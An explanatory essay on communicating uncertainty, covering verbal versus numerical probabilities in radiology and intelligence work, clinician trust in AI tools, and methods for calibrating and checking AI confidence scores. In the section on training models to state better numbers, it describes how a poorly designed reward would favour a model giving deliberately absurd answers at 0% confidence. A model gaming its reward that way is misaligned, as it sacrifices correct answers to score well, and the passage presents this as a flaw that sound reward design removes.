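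The psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that people may prefer words to numbers because words make their judgements harder to verify. Brady makes a similar accusation against his fellow radiologists. He writes that no test is 100% accurate, but that radiologists shouldn't use that fact to "cultivate the semblance of never being wrong".

Neither of them shows how often self-protection is the motive. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, list fear of legal trouble as one reason for hedging, along with real diagnostic uncertainty, difficult cases and the wish to soften bad news. A referring doctor who reads "cannot be excluded" cannot tell which reason applies, and so may distrust an honest hedge as much as one made out of fear.

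Discouraging hedges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zafar and colleagues counted certainty phrases in radiology reports at a hospital in Karachi before and after training sessions on how to use them. The share of phrases that expressed high certainty, such as "consistent with", rose from 28% in the first 40 reports to 46% in the last 50. This was mainly because the radiologists used fewer intermediate phrases such as "may represent", which fell from 1.30 to 0.56 per report. High-certainty phrases also fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52 per report.

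The study used different cases each time and didn't check the reports against final diagnoses. The radiologists may have dropped unnecessary hedges or become overconfident. If the hospital had recorded probabilities and outcomes, it could have found out which.

### Acting on a phrase

A hedge can strongly affect what a doctor does without indicating how large the risk is. Zafar and colleagues cite a finding by Rosenkrantz that the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for "benign cyst". The longer phrase presumably expresses more doubt, so some of that difference may be justified. But the risk of a tumour could be 1% or 20%, and a doctor would need to know which before deciding whether another scan was worthwhile.

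Military planning has the same difficulty. Friedman and colleagues point out that US doctrine tells planners to identify the course of action with the highest chance of success, but not necessarily to say what that chance is. The best of several bad plans may still not be worth trying. Budescu and Wallsten (1995) write in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* that "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions". A commander either launches the operation or doesn't, so somebody has to decide whether "a fair chance" is good enough.

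Phrases are also hard to combine. Suppose an attack requires two independent steps, and separate reports call each one "likely". In the official US intelligence lexicon, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, so the probability of both steps is between 30% and 64%. The attack could therefore be "unlikely", "roughly even chance" or "likely". If both reports had given 75%, the reader could have multiplied the figures to get 56%. Experts regularly have to combine estimates in this way, but nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words, as Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) observe in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*.

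Intelligence users' complaints mostly come from cases that ended badly. Kennedy resented his advisers' vagueness after the Bay of Pigs, and Friedman and colleagues write that General Gray was still "severely troubled" in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. Both men knew the invasion had failed, which makes a missing number look more important than it may have seemed at the time.

After the Iraq war, the US Senate criticised the 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons for a different fault, failing to "explain the details of the reporting". Broniatowski (2019) uses this case in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* to argue that analysts should communicate the gist of a judgement, meaning its bottom line in context. He argues that decision makers usually know a lot about policy but may lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis correctly. His argument is compatible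 with using numbers, since the report could have included both Gray's 30% and its gist, that the plan would probably fail.

### The preference paradox

People keep writing vague phrases despite the trouble they cause. In the 1980s, Wallsten, Zwick, Kemp and Budescu surveyed more than 400 people and found that 65% preferred to use words when expressing uncertainty to others, but 70% preferred to receive numbers. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) report these results in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this pattern "the preference paradox" in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*.

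The paradox holds on average but not for most individuals. Only 36% of respondents preferred one format for giving information and the other for receiving it. If everyone chose either words or numbers for each question, the percentages imply that nearly all of this group wanted to give words and receive numbers. Roughly 30% preferred words in both roles, and about 35% preferred numbers in both. A designer who assumed every reader wanted numbers would therefore disappoint a substantial minority.

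People can reasonably prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, because expressing a probability is a different task from interpreting one. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues cite a psychologist, Zimmer, who argued that words are the more natural way to think about probability and that producing numbers takes more mental effort. But numbers are less work for the reader. In their first experiment, Jaffe-Katz and colleagues showed 20 people pairs of expressions and timed how long they took to pick the higher or lower probability. People compared two numbers faster than two phrases, even though the numbers were spelled out ("twenty %") so that reading digits wouldn't give an unfair advantage.

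The format that is easier to write isn't necessarily better. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged the same events in words and in numbers, and the numerical judgements were more reliable, precise and consistent. Incentives can also change which format people prefer. *Learning to communicate risk information in groups* (Ting and Wallsten, 2008) cites a 1991 study by Erev, Wallsten and Neal showing that forecasters learn to choose words or numbers according to which earns their group more on average. A preference for words is therefore weak evidence that someone can't give useful numbers.

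Psychologists have generally believed that doctors and intelligence analysts share a preference for expressing probabilities in words, although some have questioned how general this preference is. People may choose words when they are unsure because of gaps in their own knowledge, and numbers when they are describing how often something happens. If so, the same radiologist might write "probably an old fracture" in one sentence and "5% of patients develop complications" in the next.

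Intelligence organisations have mostly adopted words, the format that writers prefer. After the failure over Iraq, virtually all the organisations that set policies for communicating probability chose standardised phrases, according to Dhami and Mandel's *Words or numbers?*. This article on intelligence analysis shares its main title with the drug side-effect review. Irwin and Mandel (2022) note in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* that organisations in several other fields also use words. These choices show what institutions are willing to write, but their readers may prefer a different format.

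### Objections to numbers

Lowenthal objects that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". He thinks an analyst who says 7 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 is "back to relying on gut feeling". Friedman and colleagues trace similar doubts to John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities were worthless unless they came from plenty of reliable data, and to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know."

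Lowenthal is right that many of these numbers come from intuition, but an intuitive judgement can still be accurate. In the forecasting tournament, rounding made forecasts worse, which shows that fine distinctions can contain information. The tournament's participants were volunteers, but Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied Canadian intelligence reports and, according to Friedman and colleagues, found the forecasts surprisingly well calibrated. That answers the charge that analysts' probabilities are arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Lowenthal, because calibrated analysts might still be unable to tell a 6-in-10 case from a 7-in-10 one. An agency would have to test that separately.

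Budescu and Wallsten, who had helped to document the preference for receiving numbers, also objected to the standard advice to use them as "not uniformly correct". They thought a statement should be no more precise than the uncertainty behind it. They imagined a weather forecaster who is unwilling to be more exact than 60% to 80% about the chance that the temperature will exceed 75°F. Announcing 70% would hide her doubt about the figure, whereas saying "a good chance" would at least let listeners know that she is being approximate.

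A speaker can also give a range, such as "60% to 80%", and Budescu and Wallsten accept that this shows both the estimate and its imprecision. They argue that words can express more nuance, such as which part of the range the speaker considers most plausible. But readers disagree so widely about what phrases mean that many would probably miss it.

Their other warning, which is harder to answer, is that a precise probability of a vague event is meaningless, as in "a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be warm". An AI system that gives an 82% chance that a patient is "deteriorating" has the same problem. Unless its designers define deterioration and the period the figure covers, nobody can score the number's accuracy, just as nobody could score a verbal estimate.

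The National Intelligence Council worried about how readers would interpret precise numbers, which it said "would imply more rigor than we intend". In the experiments with national security professionals, the problems arose when people produced numbers rather than when they read them. The council therefore had more reason to worry about its analysts than its readers, and training and scoring those analysts would address the problem more directly than vague wording.

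Some organisations, such as the Early Warning Project, publish numbers despite the same concerns. The project publishes forecasts of mass atrocities on the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's website, and *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* explains why it uses numbers. The project calls the true probabilities "fundamentally unknowable", but expects its figures to be more accurate than vague warnings. Barbara Mellers, one of the tournament researchers, told the project that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting it is vague phrases that reduce accuracy.

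Fear of liability is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. A radiology report is also a legal document, and a radiologist who wrote "5% chance of cancer" about a patient who turned out to have it might expect a lawyer to quote the figure. Vague wording may feel safer. It didn't protect the imaginary financial adviser in experiments by Collins and Mandel when an "unlikely" event happened, although a court might judge a missed cancer differently.

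Records comparing radiologists' estimates with outcomes would protect some radiologists and expose others. If about 5 in 100 of the patients a radiologist rated at 5% had cancer, she could show that one such case was no sign of carelessness. If 15 in 100 did, the record would count against her. Professionals who fear numbers for this reason are right that numbers could expose them, but their patients and colleagues have an interest in those records being kept.

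### What clinicians ask of AI systems

Clinicians who use AI raise some of these complaints too, along with others that have little to do with words or numbers. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested a system called AICare with 16 nephrology and obstetrics staff, from medical students and nurses to chief physicians. The nephrology staff judged dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth. Each participant assessed five cases with AICare and five from patient records alone.

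AICare shows how a patient's estimated risk has changed from visit to visit and which test results contributed most to it. This design came from earlier interviews, in which clinicians rejected systems that gave only a static risk score because the score did not show how the disease had developed. One nurse in the study said, "Seeing the risk trend over time is far more valuable than a single score." A chief physician described using the system as "a process of verification and comparison", in which she checked whether her own reasoning agreed with the data.

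The same checking could destroy trust. AICare also includes a summary written by a language model, and in one case the summary flagged "digestive system disease" as a risk when the patient's recorded value for it was zero. The chief physician said that a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. She could catch the error only because she could compare the summary with the data. Such errors are a particular danger in fluent text because language models can word a false statement as confidently as a true one, whereas a reader can at least tell from a radiologist's hedge that the radiologist has doubts.

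Other objections were to the AI itself, and replacing "high risk" with "82%" would not address them. A different chief physician distrusted the system because it gave weight to a blood test, cystatin C, where medical knowledge suggested it shouldn't. An obstetrician questioned how it filled in missing values. A resident pointed out that it couldn't observe a patient's mental state or swelling.

The resident's objection does explain why a doctor might want the evidence as well as a number. Even a calibrated 40% is an average over patients whose records the system groups as similar. A doctor who notices that her patient has become confused knows something the figure leaves out, and she needs to see what went into the figure to judge how far to adjust it.

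Checking the evidence made clinicians more confident, but it's unclear whether it made them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who were right in 25 of 40 judgements without AICare and 29 of 40 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 right out of 25, while the three junior ones fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. The sample is too small to show that the system harms junior clinicians, but these results are a good reason not to treat higher confidence as a benefit in itself.

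The experiment also can't show that evidence works better than a number, because AICare displayed both and no group saw the risk figure alone. The researchers recruited the participants through professional contacts, and people may judge a system more favourably when its developers are asking the questions.

One obstetrician wanted explicit risk percentages at particular points in pregnancy, such as 28 or 34 weeks, rather than the written recommendations, which she found poorly suited to her work. Obstetric protocols depend on gestational age, so she knew which decisions the figures would inform. The clinicians who rejected bare scores wanted to know why a patient was at risk and whether the risk was rising. A report can meet both requests by giving the risk at 34 weeks and showing what has changed since the last visit.

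Clinicians said less about local validation, which would show them how often the system had been right about patients like theirs. AICare can compare a patient with a wider group, and some staff liked using this to set local safety thresholds. But another obstetrician thought the feature was for engineers validating the model, not for doctors at the point of care. A system can list sensible risk factors and still often be wrong. The nephrology model separated patients who died from those who survived with an AUROC of 0.898 in development tests, but only 0.643 on the ten cases in the accuracy comparison. Ten cases are too few to prove that the model had got worse, but a doctor checking one patient's test results could not have noticed if it had.

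Good benchmark results don't translate directly into trust. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by language models and some by other physicians. The physicians generally judged models with higher benchmark scores to be more capable, but each further gain in score made less difference. They may have valued qualities that the benchmarks don't measure, or they may have been unable to see real differences between the best models. If the second explanation is right, even an expert who reads the reasoning closely would need a record of outcomes to know which model to believe.

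## How to produce and check calibrated numbers

Outcome records that would help a physician choose between models can also help a developer correct a model's numbers. The developer has to define the event each number refers to, find a signal of how likely it is, turn the signal into a probability, and test the probability on new cases.

### Defining the event

The probability that a system's answer is correct can be very different from the probability that the patient has the disease. If a system answers "bacterial pneumonia" and is 55% likely to be right, the patient could have an 85% chance of having some kind of pneumonia, because the answer would be wrong if the pneumonia were viral.

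When an event is rare, a prediction that it won't happen can sound reassuring even if it implies an unusually high risk. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used hospital notes to predict whether patients would die within seven days of discharge, and 0.88% of them did. A system that always answered "will survive" would be right for more than 99% of patients. A confidence of 95% in "will survive" therefore implies a 5% risk of death, nearly six times the average.

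If the number is the probability that an answer is correct, it also depends on how the grader defines "correct". *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained models on trivia questions and accepted an answer if its word-overlap score against a reference answer was above 0.5. That may be good enough for trivia, but in radiology "left lung nodule" would score 0.67 against "right lung nodule" and pass. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated by this standard and still mislead a surgeon.

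### Sources of the signal

**Output probabilities.** An image classifier calculates a probability for each category, and a language model calculates one for each piece of text it might write next. These probabilities require no extra computation, but the developer needs access to them. A language model's probabilities measure how likely it is to write certain words, which isn't the same as how likely the claim is to be true.

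*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a further problem with models that reason before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the words of the final answer get a high probability even if the reasoning was weak. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the average probability of the answer's words was far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. It still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, the best of all the methods compared.

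**Agreement between samples.** A developer without access to output probabilities can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the developer calculates the entropy from each group's share *s* of the answers:

entropy = −Σ *s* log₂ *s*

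Suppose a model diagnoses the same patient ten times. Six answers mean a blood clot in the lung, three mean pneumonia and one means pleurisy. The entropy of these answers is 1.30 bits, compared with zero if all ten had agreed. If the six clot answers used three different wordings, two answers each, and the developer counted each wording as a different diagnosis, the entropy would rise to 2.25 bits and the model would look much less certain than it was.

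Sampling multiplies the compute needed, and the grouping model can make mistakes. The developer also has to use past outcomes to convert entropy into a probability of being right. The most serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, as happened when Byun and colleagues tested models on medical images.

Verbalised confidence, a number the model states itself, is the easiest signal to get, but models that haven't been trained for calibration tend to state high numbers whatever the question. Before Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model, it mostly chose 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared several signals on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was right about 60% of the time.

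| Signal | What it needs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, untrained | One answer | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Probability of the answer's words | Output probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe | Internal states and graded answers | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated number, after training | Graded answers and retraining | 0.023 | 0.859 |

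The probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. It did very well here, but on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions it hadn't been trained on, its ECE rose to 0.210 and its AUROC fell to 0.551. So good results on one kind of question are only weak evidence that a probe will do well on another.

### Recalibrating on held-out cases

Recalibration needs held-out cases, meaning cases with known outcomes that the developer didn't use to train the system.

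Suppose a developer has 500 held-out answers given with 90% confidence, of which 360 (72%) were right, and another 500 given with 60% confidence, of which 200 (40%) were right. Four common methods would correct these confidence numbers as follows.

| Method | What it does | 90% becomes | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides the log-odds by one number, *T* | 69% | 54% |
| Platt scaling | Multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another | 72% | 40% |
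| Isotonic regression | Fits the best step-shaped curve that never falls | 72% | 40% |
| Binning | Replaces each number with the success rate in its bin | 72% | 40% |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the 90% group alone, temperature scaling could match the observed rate of 72% exactly, because dividing the log-odds of 90% (2.197) by *T* = 2.33 gives the log-odds of 72% (0.944). But the same *T* would turn 60% into about 54%, when only 40% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling moves every number towards or away from 50%, so it can never move one from above 50% to below it. The table shows the best compromise, at a *T* of about 2.67.

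Platt scaling can shift the whole curve as well as stretch it, so it fits both groups. It might not fit more than two, because it assumes a smooth curve of a particular shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw number shouldn't mean a lower chance of being right. If 65% of answers given at 80% confidence were right and only 61% of those at 85%, it would merge the two groups and, if they were the same size, give both 63%. Binning allows a higher raw number to mean a lower chance of being right, but it needs enough cases in every bin. VOCAL applied the same idea to words by fitting a value to each confidence phrase.

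In the example, changing 90% to 72% reduces that group's Brier score from 0.234 to 0.202. With 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from about 68% to 76%. The developer should check the new number on a third set of cases, because a curve will usually fit the cases used to draw it.

Recalibration can't make a system better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. If answers labeled 90% and answers labeled 60% were both right 72% of the time, the corrected label for all of them would be 72%. The system would then be no more useful than System B in the security-alert example.

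The same would have happened to MedGemma on the hardest image questions used by Senoglu and colleagues, where its AUROC was slightly below chance. Order-preserving recalibration could have improved its Brier score only by giving nearly every answer a confidence of roughly 24%, the model's overall accuracy.

### Training models to state better numbers

Training can reward a model for stating a better number in the first place. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. If the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, the algebra used earlier for a reader's error gives an average reward of:

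−*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. So the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If that probability is 72%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.0324.

But the model also chooses which answer to give, and this reward alone could encourage bad ones. Under it, an honest 50% earns −0.25 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence earns zero, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues avoid this in their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), by adding a point for a right answer. With *o* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

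reward = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²

The average reward is then *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². When the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*, this is *p*², so the average reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

Adding a point for a correct answer doesn't work with every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is worse than the zero earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported at 0% confidence. Rewarding Doubt uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by training only the confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the training treats that answer as fixed.

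Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a Brier score without reinforcement learning. Before a model writes a confidence figure, it assigns a probability *w*ᵢ to each value *i* from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error of every possible value and weights it by that probability:

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ(*o* − *i*/100)²

The average loss is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the value closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 67%, splitting the weight equally between 57% and 77% adds 0.01 to the average loss, even though the two values average 67%.

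The table compares models trained with each method to the same kind of model trained without it. For RLCR, the baseline is a model rewarded only for right answers. Each cell shows ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | Questions | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.69 |
| RLCR | Six other sets | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.86 |
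| Rewarding Doubt | MedQA | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.66 |
| ConfTuner | HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.74 |
| ConfTuner | Four other sets | 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.66 |

All three methods brought the calibration error close to zero on the kind of question used in training but did much worse on other kinds. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Rewarding Doubt didn't reduce the ECE (0.293 against 0.282), although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar questions is often still high, and they found that their model's confidence in competing answers to such questions could add up to more than 100%.

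RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as the model rewarded only for right answers, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and prompting the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only to 0.09.

ConfTuner needed 2,000 training questions and four minutes on four graphics processors, while Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one. ConfTuner reduced the average ECE over all five sets from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model.

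Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to rate the answers of GPT-4o, which they couldn't retrain. The ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A hospital with enough graded answers could therefore add a calibrated confidence number to a closed system without the supplier's help.

In one experiment, they trained the Llama model to state percentages, then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. Its average AUROC was 0.674 with percentages and 0.651 with labels. They suggest the labels' coarseness may explain the small drop.

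The medical image tests are harder for these methods. After ConfTuner training on easier images, MedGemma's ECE on the hardest set was still 0.561. Senoglu and colleagues' method trains the model on four versions of each question, pairing the real image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. It rewards the model for lowering its confidence by as much as its accuracy falls when the image is replaced with a black one. This reduced the ECE on the hardest set to 0.184, but the Brier score was 0.257, worse than the 0.181 the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

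### Training for faithfulness

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that mainly targets faithfulness rather than calibration. It trains a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence, which is estimated from the agreement between repeated answers.

The model answers a question several times, with a confidence score for each sentence. It then predicts what share of those scores are faithful. If the predicted share is *F*ₚ and the measured share is *F*ₘ, the quality of this self-assessment is:

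*Z* = 1 − (*F*ₚ − *F*ₘ)²

Training already favours answers with above-average faithfulness, and the method multiplies that advantage by 1 + *Z*. An answer therefore gets the largest boost when its confidence scores are faithful and the model identified them as faithful. Smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration reduce the risk that either gets worse as faithfulness improves.

On ten sets of questions, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards left it at 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness.

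Results for a Llama model show why faithfulness isn't enough. Metacognitive feedback produced a higher faithfulness score than ordinary reinforcement learning (0.84 against 0.77), but a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20), which compares the model's internal confidence with its accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say the right balance depends on the use. For a doctor who has to act on a diagnosis, calibration against outcomes matters more than faithfulness.

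### A clinical method: CURA

CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment) estimates a patient's risk of an outcome, not the chance that an answer is correct. A language model first learns to predict the outcome from clinical notes. It then converts each note into a list of numbers, so that patients with similar notes have similar lists. Several small classifiers estimate the patient's risk, and CURA averages their estimates.

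Two additions to the training are meant to make the predicted risks more trustworthy. One penalises the system for being confident when it gives the true outcome a low probability. The other finds the patients with the most similar notes and pulls the predicted risk towards the share of them who had the outcome, most strongly when their outcomes are mixed. If 40 of 100 similar patients died, for example, the training discourages a prediction close to 0% or 100%.

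Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five tasks using records from a single hospital centre. CURA had a better Brier score than ordinary training on all five. The table shows three of the tasks with one of the language models, BioGPT. The last column shows the Brier score for giving every patient the average risk, calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | Share of patients | CURA's AUROC | Ordinary Brier score | CURA's Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
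|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.892 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.890 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Discharge within 12 hours of admission | 0.74% | 0.594 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA roughly halved the Brier score for seven-day mortality, but a constant forecast of 0.88% would have done better still. WashU's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* describes CURA's estimates as more trustworthy, but this result supports that only in comparison with other training methods. CURA probably does worse than the constant because its training gives extra weight to rare outcomes, to keep the model from missing them, and this pushes the predicted risks too high. Recalibration should help, because CURA ranks patients well (AUROC 0.892), which a constant forecast can't do.

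Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients who had the outcome despite a low predicted risk and a low uncertainty score. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. But the uncertainty score is calculated from the predicted risk, and its cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to a risk of about 1.3%. A system that gave every patient a 2% risk would have a false reassurance rate of zero, so the measure means little without also checking calibration.

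### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to build prediction sets, and it doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses to contain the true one 90% of the time, and doctors have confirmed the diagnosis in 19 past cases. For each case, the developer records the probability the system gave to the true diagnosis, then ranks the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 18th is 0.15, the system lists every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 0.15.

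For a new patient, the system might give pneumonia 0.62, a clot in the lung 0.20, heart failure 0.12 and everything else 0.06. The list would contain pneumonia and a clot. If the system gave pneumonia 0.93 for another patient, the list would contain only pneumonia.

The method works if the new case and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have arrived in any order. The new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any place when all 20 true diagnoses are ranked by their assigned probabilities. It therefore has a 90% chance (18 in 20) of ranking in the top 18, in which case its assigned probability is at least 0.15 and it goes on the list.

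This guarantee is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as new ones. A hospital's actual rate would typically differ from 90% by 6 or 7 percentage points with 19 past cases, and by about 1 point with 1,000.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or subgroup. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and their lists are right 94% of the time, lists for the other 100 could be right only 54% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each subgroup, but needs enough past cases in each. Lists with a single diagnosis aren't guaranteed to be right 90% of the time either, so a doctor shouldn't assume that a diagnosis listed alone has a 90% chance of being correct. If the hospital starts seeing different patients, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee doesn't hold.

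### When to abstain

Abstention follows the same rule as the hospital's confirmatory test, with a referral to a person in place of the test. If a wrong answer costs *e*, a referral costs *r* and the person always gets the case right, the system should answer when

*p* > 1 − *r*/*e*

With a referral cost of 1 and an error cost of 10, the threshold is again 90%, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the average referral cost rises to 1.5 and the threshold falls to 85%.

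This rule needs calibrated numbers, because an overconfident system will keep cases it should refer. A rule such as "refer the least certain 20% of cases" needs only a good ranking. Li and colleagues used a rule of this kind to send a small model's least confident answers to GPT-4o. For the same number of referrals, using confidence from ConfTuner instead of the untrained model's confidence improved final accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 9.3%.

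Wang and colleagues simulated a similar rule in which the system handles the patients with the lowest uncertainty scores. At most workloads, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods. But its uncertainty score is highest at a predicted risk of 50%, which may not be where a doctor is most needed. A patient with a 10% risk of dying within a week gets a score of 0.47 out of 1, even though that risk is eleven times the average. For severe outcomes, referring every patient above a risk threshold to a doctor would be safer, with the threshold based on the harm.

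A hospital should still check a random sample of the cases the system does not refer for human review. Otherwise it will find errors in low-confidence cases but miss those in high-confidence ones.

### Checking calibration

The usual first check is a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by stated probability and plots the observed success rate in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated system's points lie close to the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. The diagram should show how many cases are in each bin, since a point based on eight cases can be far from the diagonal by chance.

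The ECE reduces the diagram to one number, which depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 answers have 81% confidence and 71 are right, and another 100 have 89% confidence and 99 are right. With ten equal bins, all 200 fall between 80% and 90%. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10.

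Adding bins can make a calibration measurement less reliable, because chance creates gaps between stated confidence and observed accuracy in small bins, just as it distorts the observed accuracy of rarely used phrases. An evaluator should therefore report the number of bins and cases, along with the AUROC and the Brier score. The CURA results show why the Brier score must be compared with that of a constant forecast.

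**Subgroups and sites.** A system can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated at every hospital, just as a single confidence figure can be wrong for both sharp and blurred images. Errors can also differ between diagnoses. The radiologists, for example, were underconfident about lung collapse and overconfident about infection. Wang and colleagues warn that their hospital data reflect existing health disparities and that CURA doesn't correct these disparities. An evaluator should draw a reliability diagram for each site and each important patient group.

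Calibration can also drift over time. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a certain scan result correctly indicates an 80% chance of it. The clinic then starts screening healthier people, and the share with the disease falls to 5%. If the result is as common as before among people with the disease and among people without it, it now indicates only a 46% chance, although the system hasn't changed. New scanners, new attack methods and model updates can have similar effects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes performance under such shifts in its definition of reliability. A hospital therefore has to keep collecting outcomes after it adopts a system, and retest the numbers whenever its patients, equipment or software change.

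### How many cases a check needs

For a success rate *p*, the number of independent cases needed to estimate it to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

An evaluator needs about 456 cases (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004) to estimate a success rate of 95% to within 2 percentage points. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825. Rates closer to 50% need more cases for the same margin, so checking the 72% in the recalibration example to within 2 points would take about 1,936.

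These case counts are for one confidence level. If only one report in five states 95%, an evaluator needs about 2,280 reports to find 456 that do. Checking that level separately at four hospitals would take more than 9,000 reports. Several scans from the same patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients, because their errors tend to occur together.

Calibration is even harder to check for rare outcomes. Among 456 patients with a predicted 0.88% risk of death, only about four would die, which is too few to tell whether the true risk was half or double the prediction. Even if a system makes no errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, so a developer who wants to print "99.9%" needs about 3,000 cases at that level without an error.

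## How to present the numbers in a high-stakes report

A report has to present a calibrated probability in a form its reader can use. An AI system might read a chest CT scan and print "findings likely represent pulmonary embolism (a clot in an artery of the lung), high confidence". "Likely" means a probability of 55–80% in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 66–100% at the IPCC, the climate panel. "High confidence" could describe the probability or the quality of the scan. The same case can illustrate a better report, using fictional clinical figures.

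### Wording the probability

Many researchers recommend frequencies, such as "70 in 100", over percentages. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a manual for EFSA by Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), points out that many of the supporting studies asked people to combine several figures, such as a test's accuracy and the share of people with the disease. Frequencies make that calculation easier. When Joslyn and Nichols tested weather forecasts that needed no such calculation, people understood percentages better than frequencies. The embolism report gives the result directly, so a percentage suits it, though frequencies can describe the past cases behind the figure.

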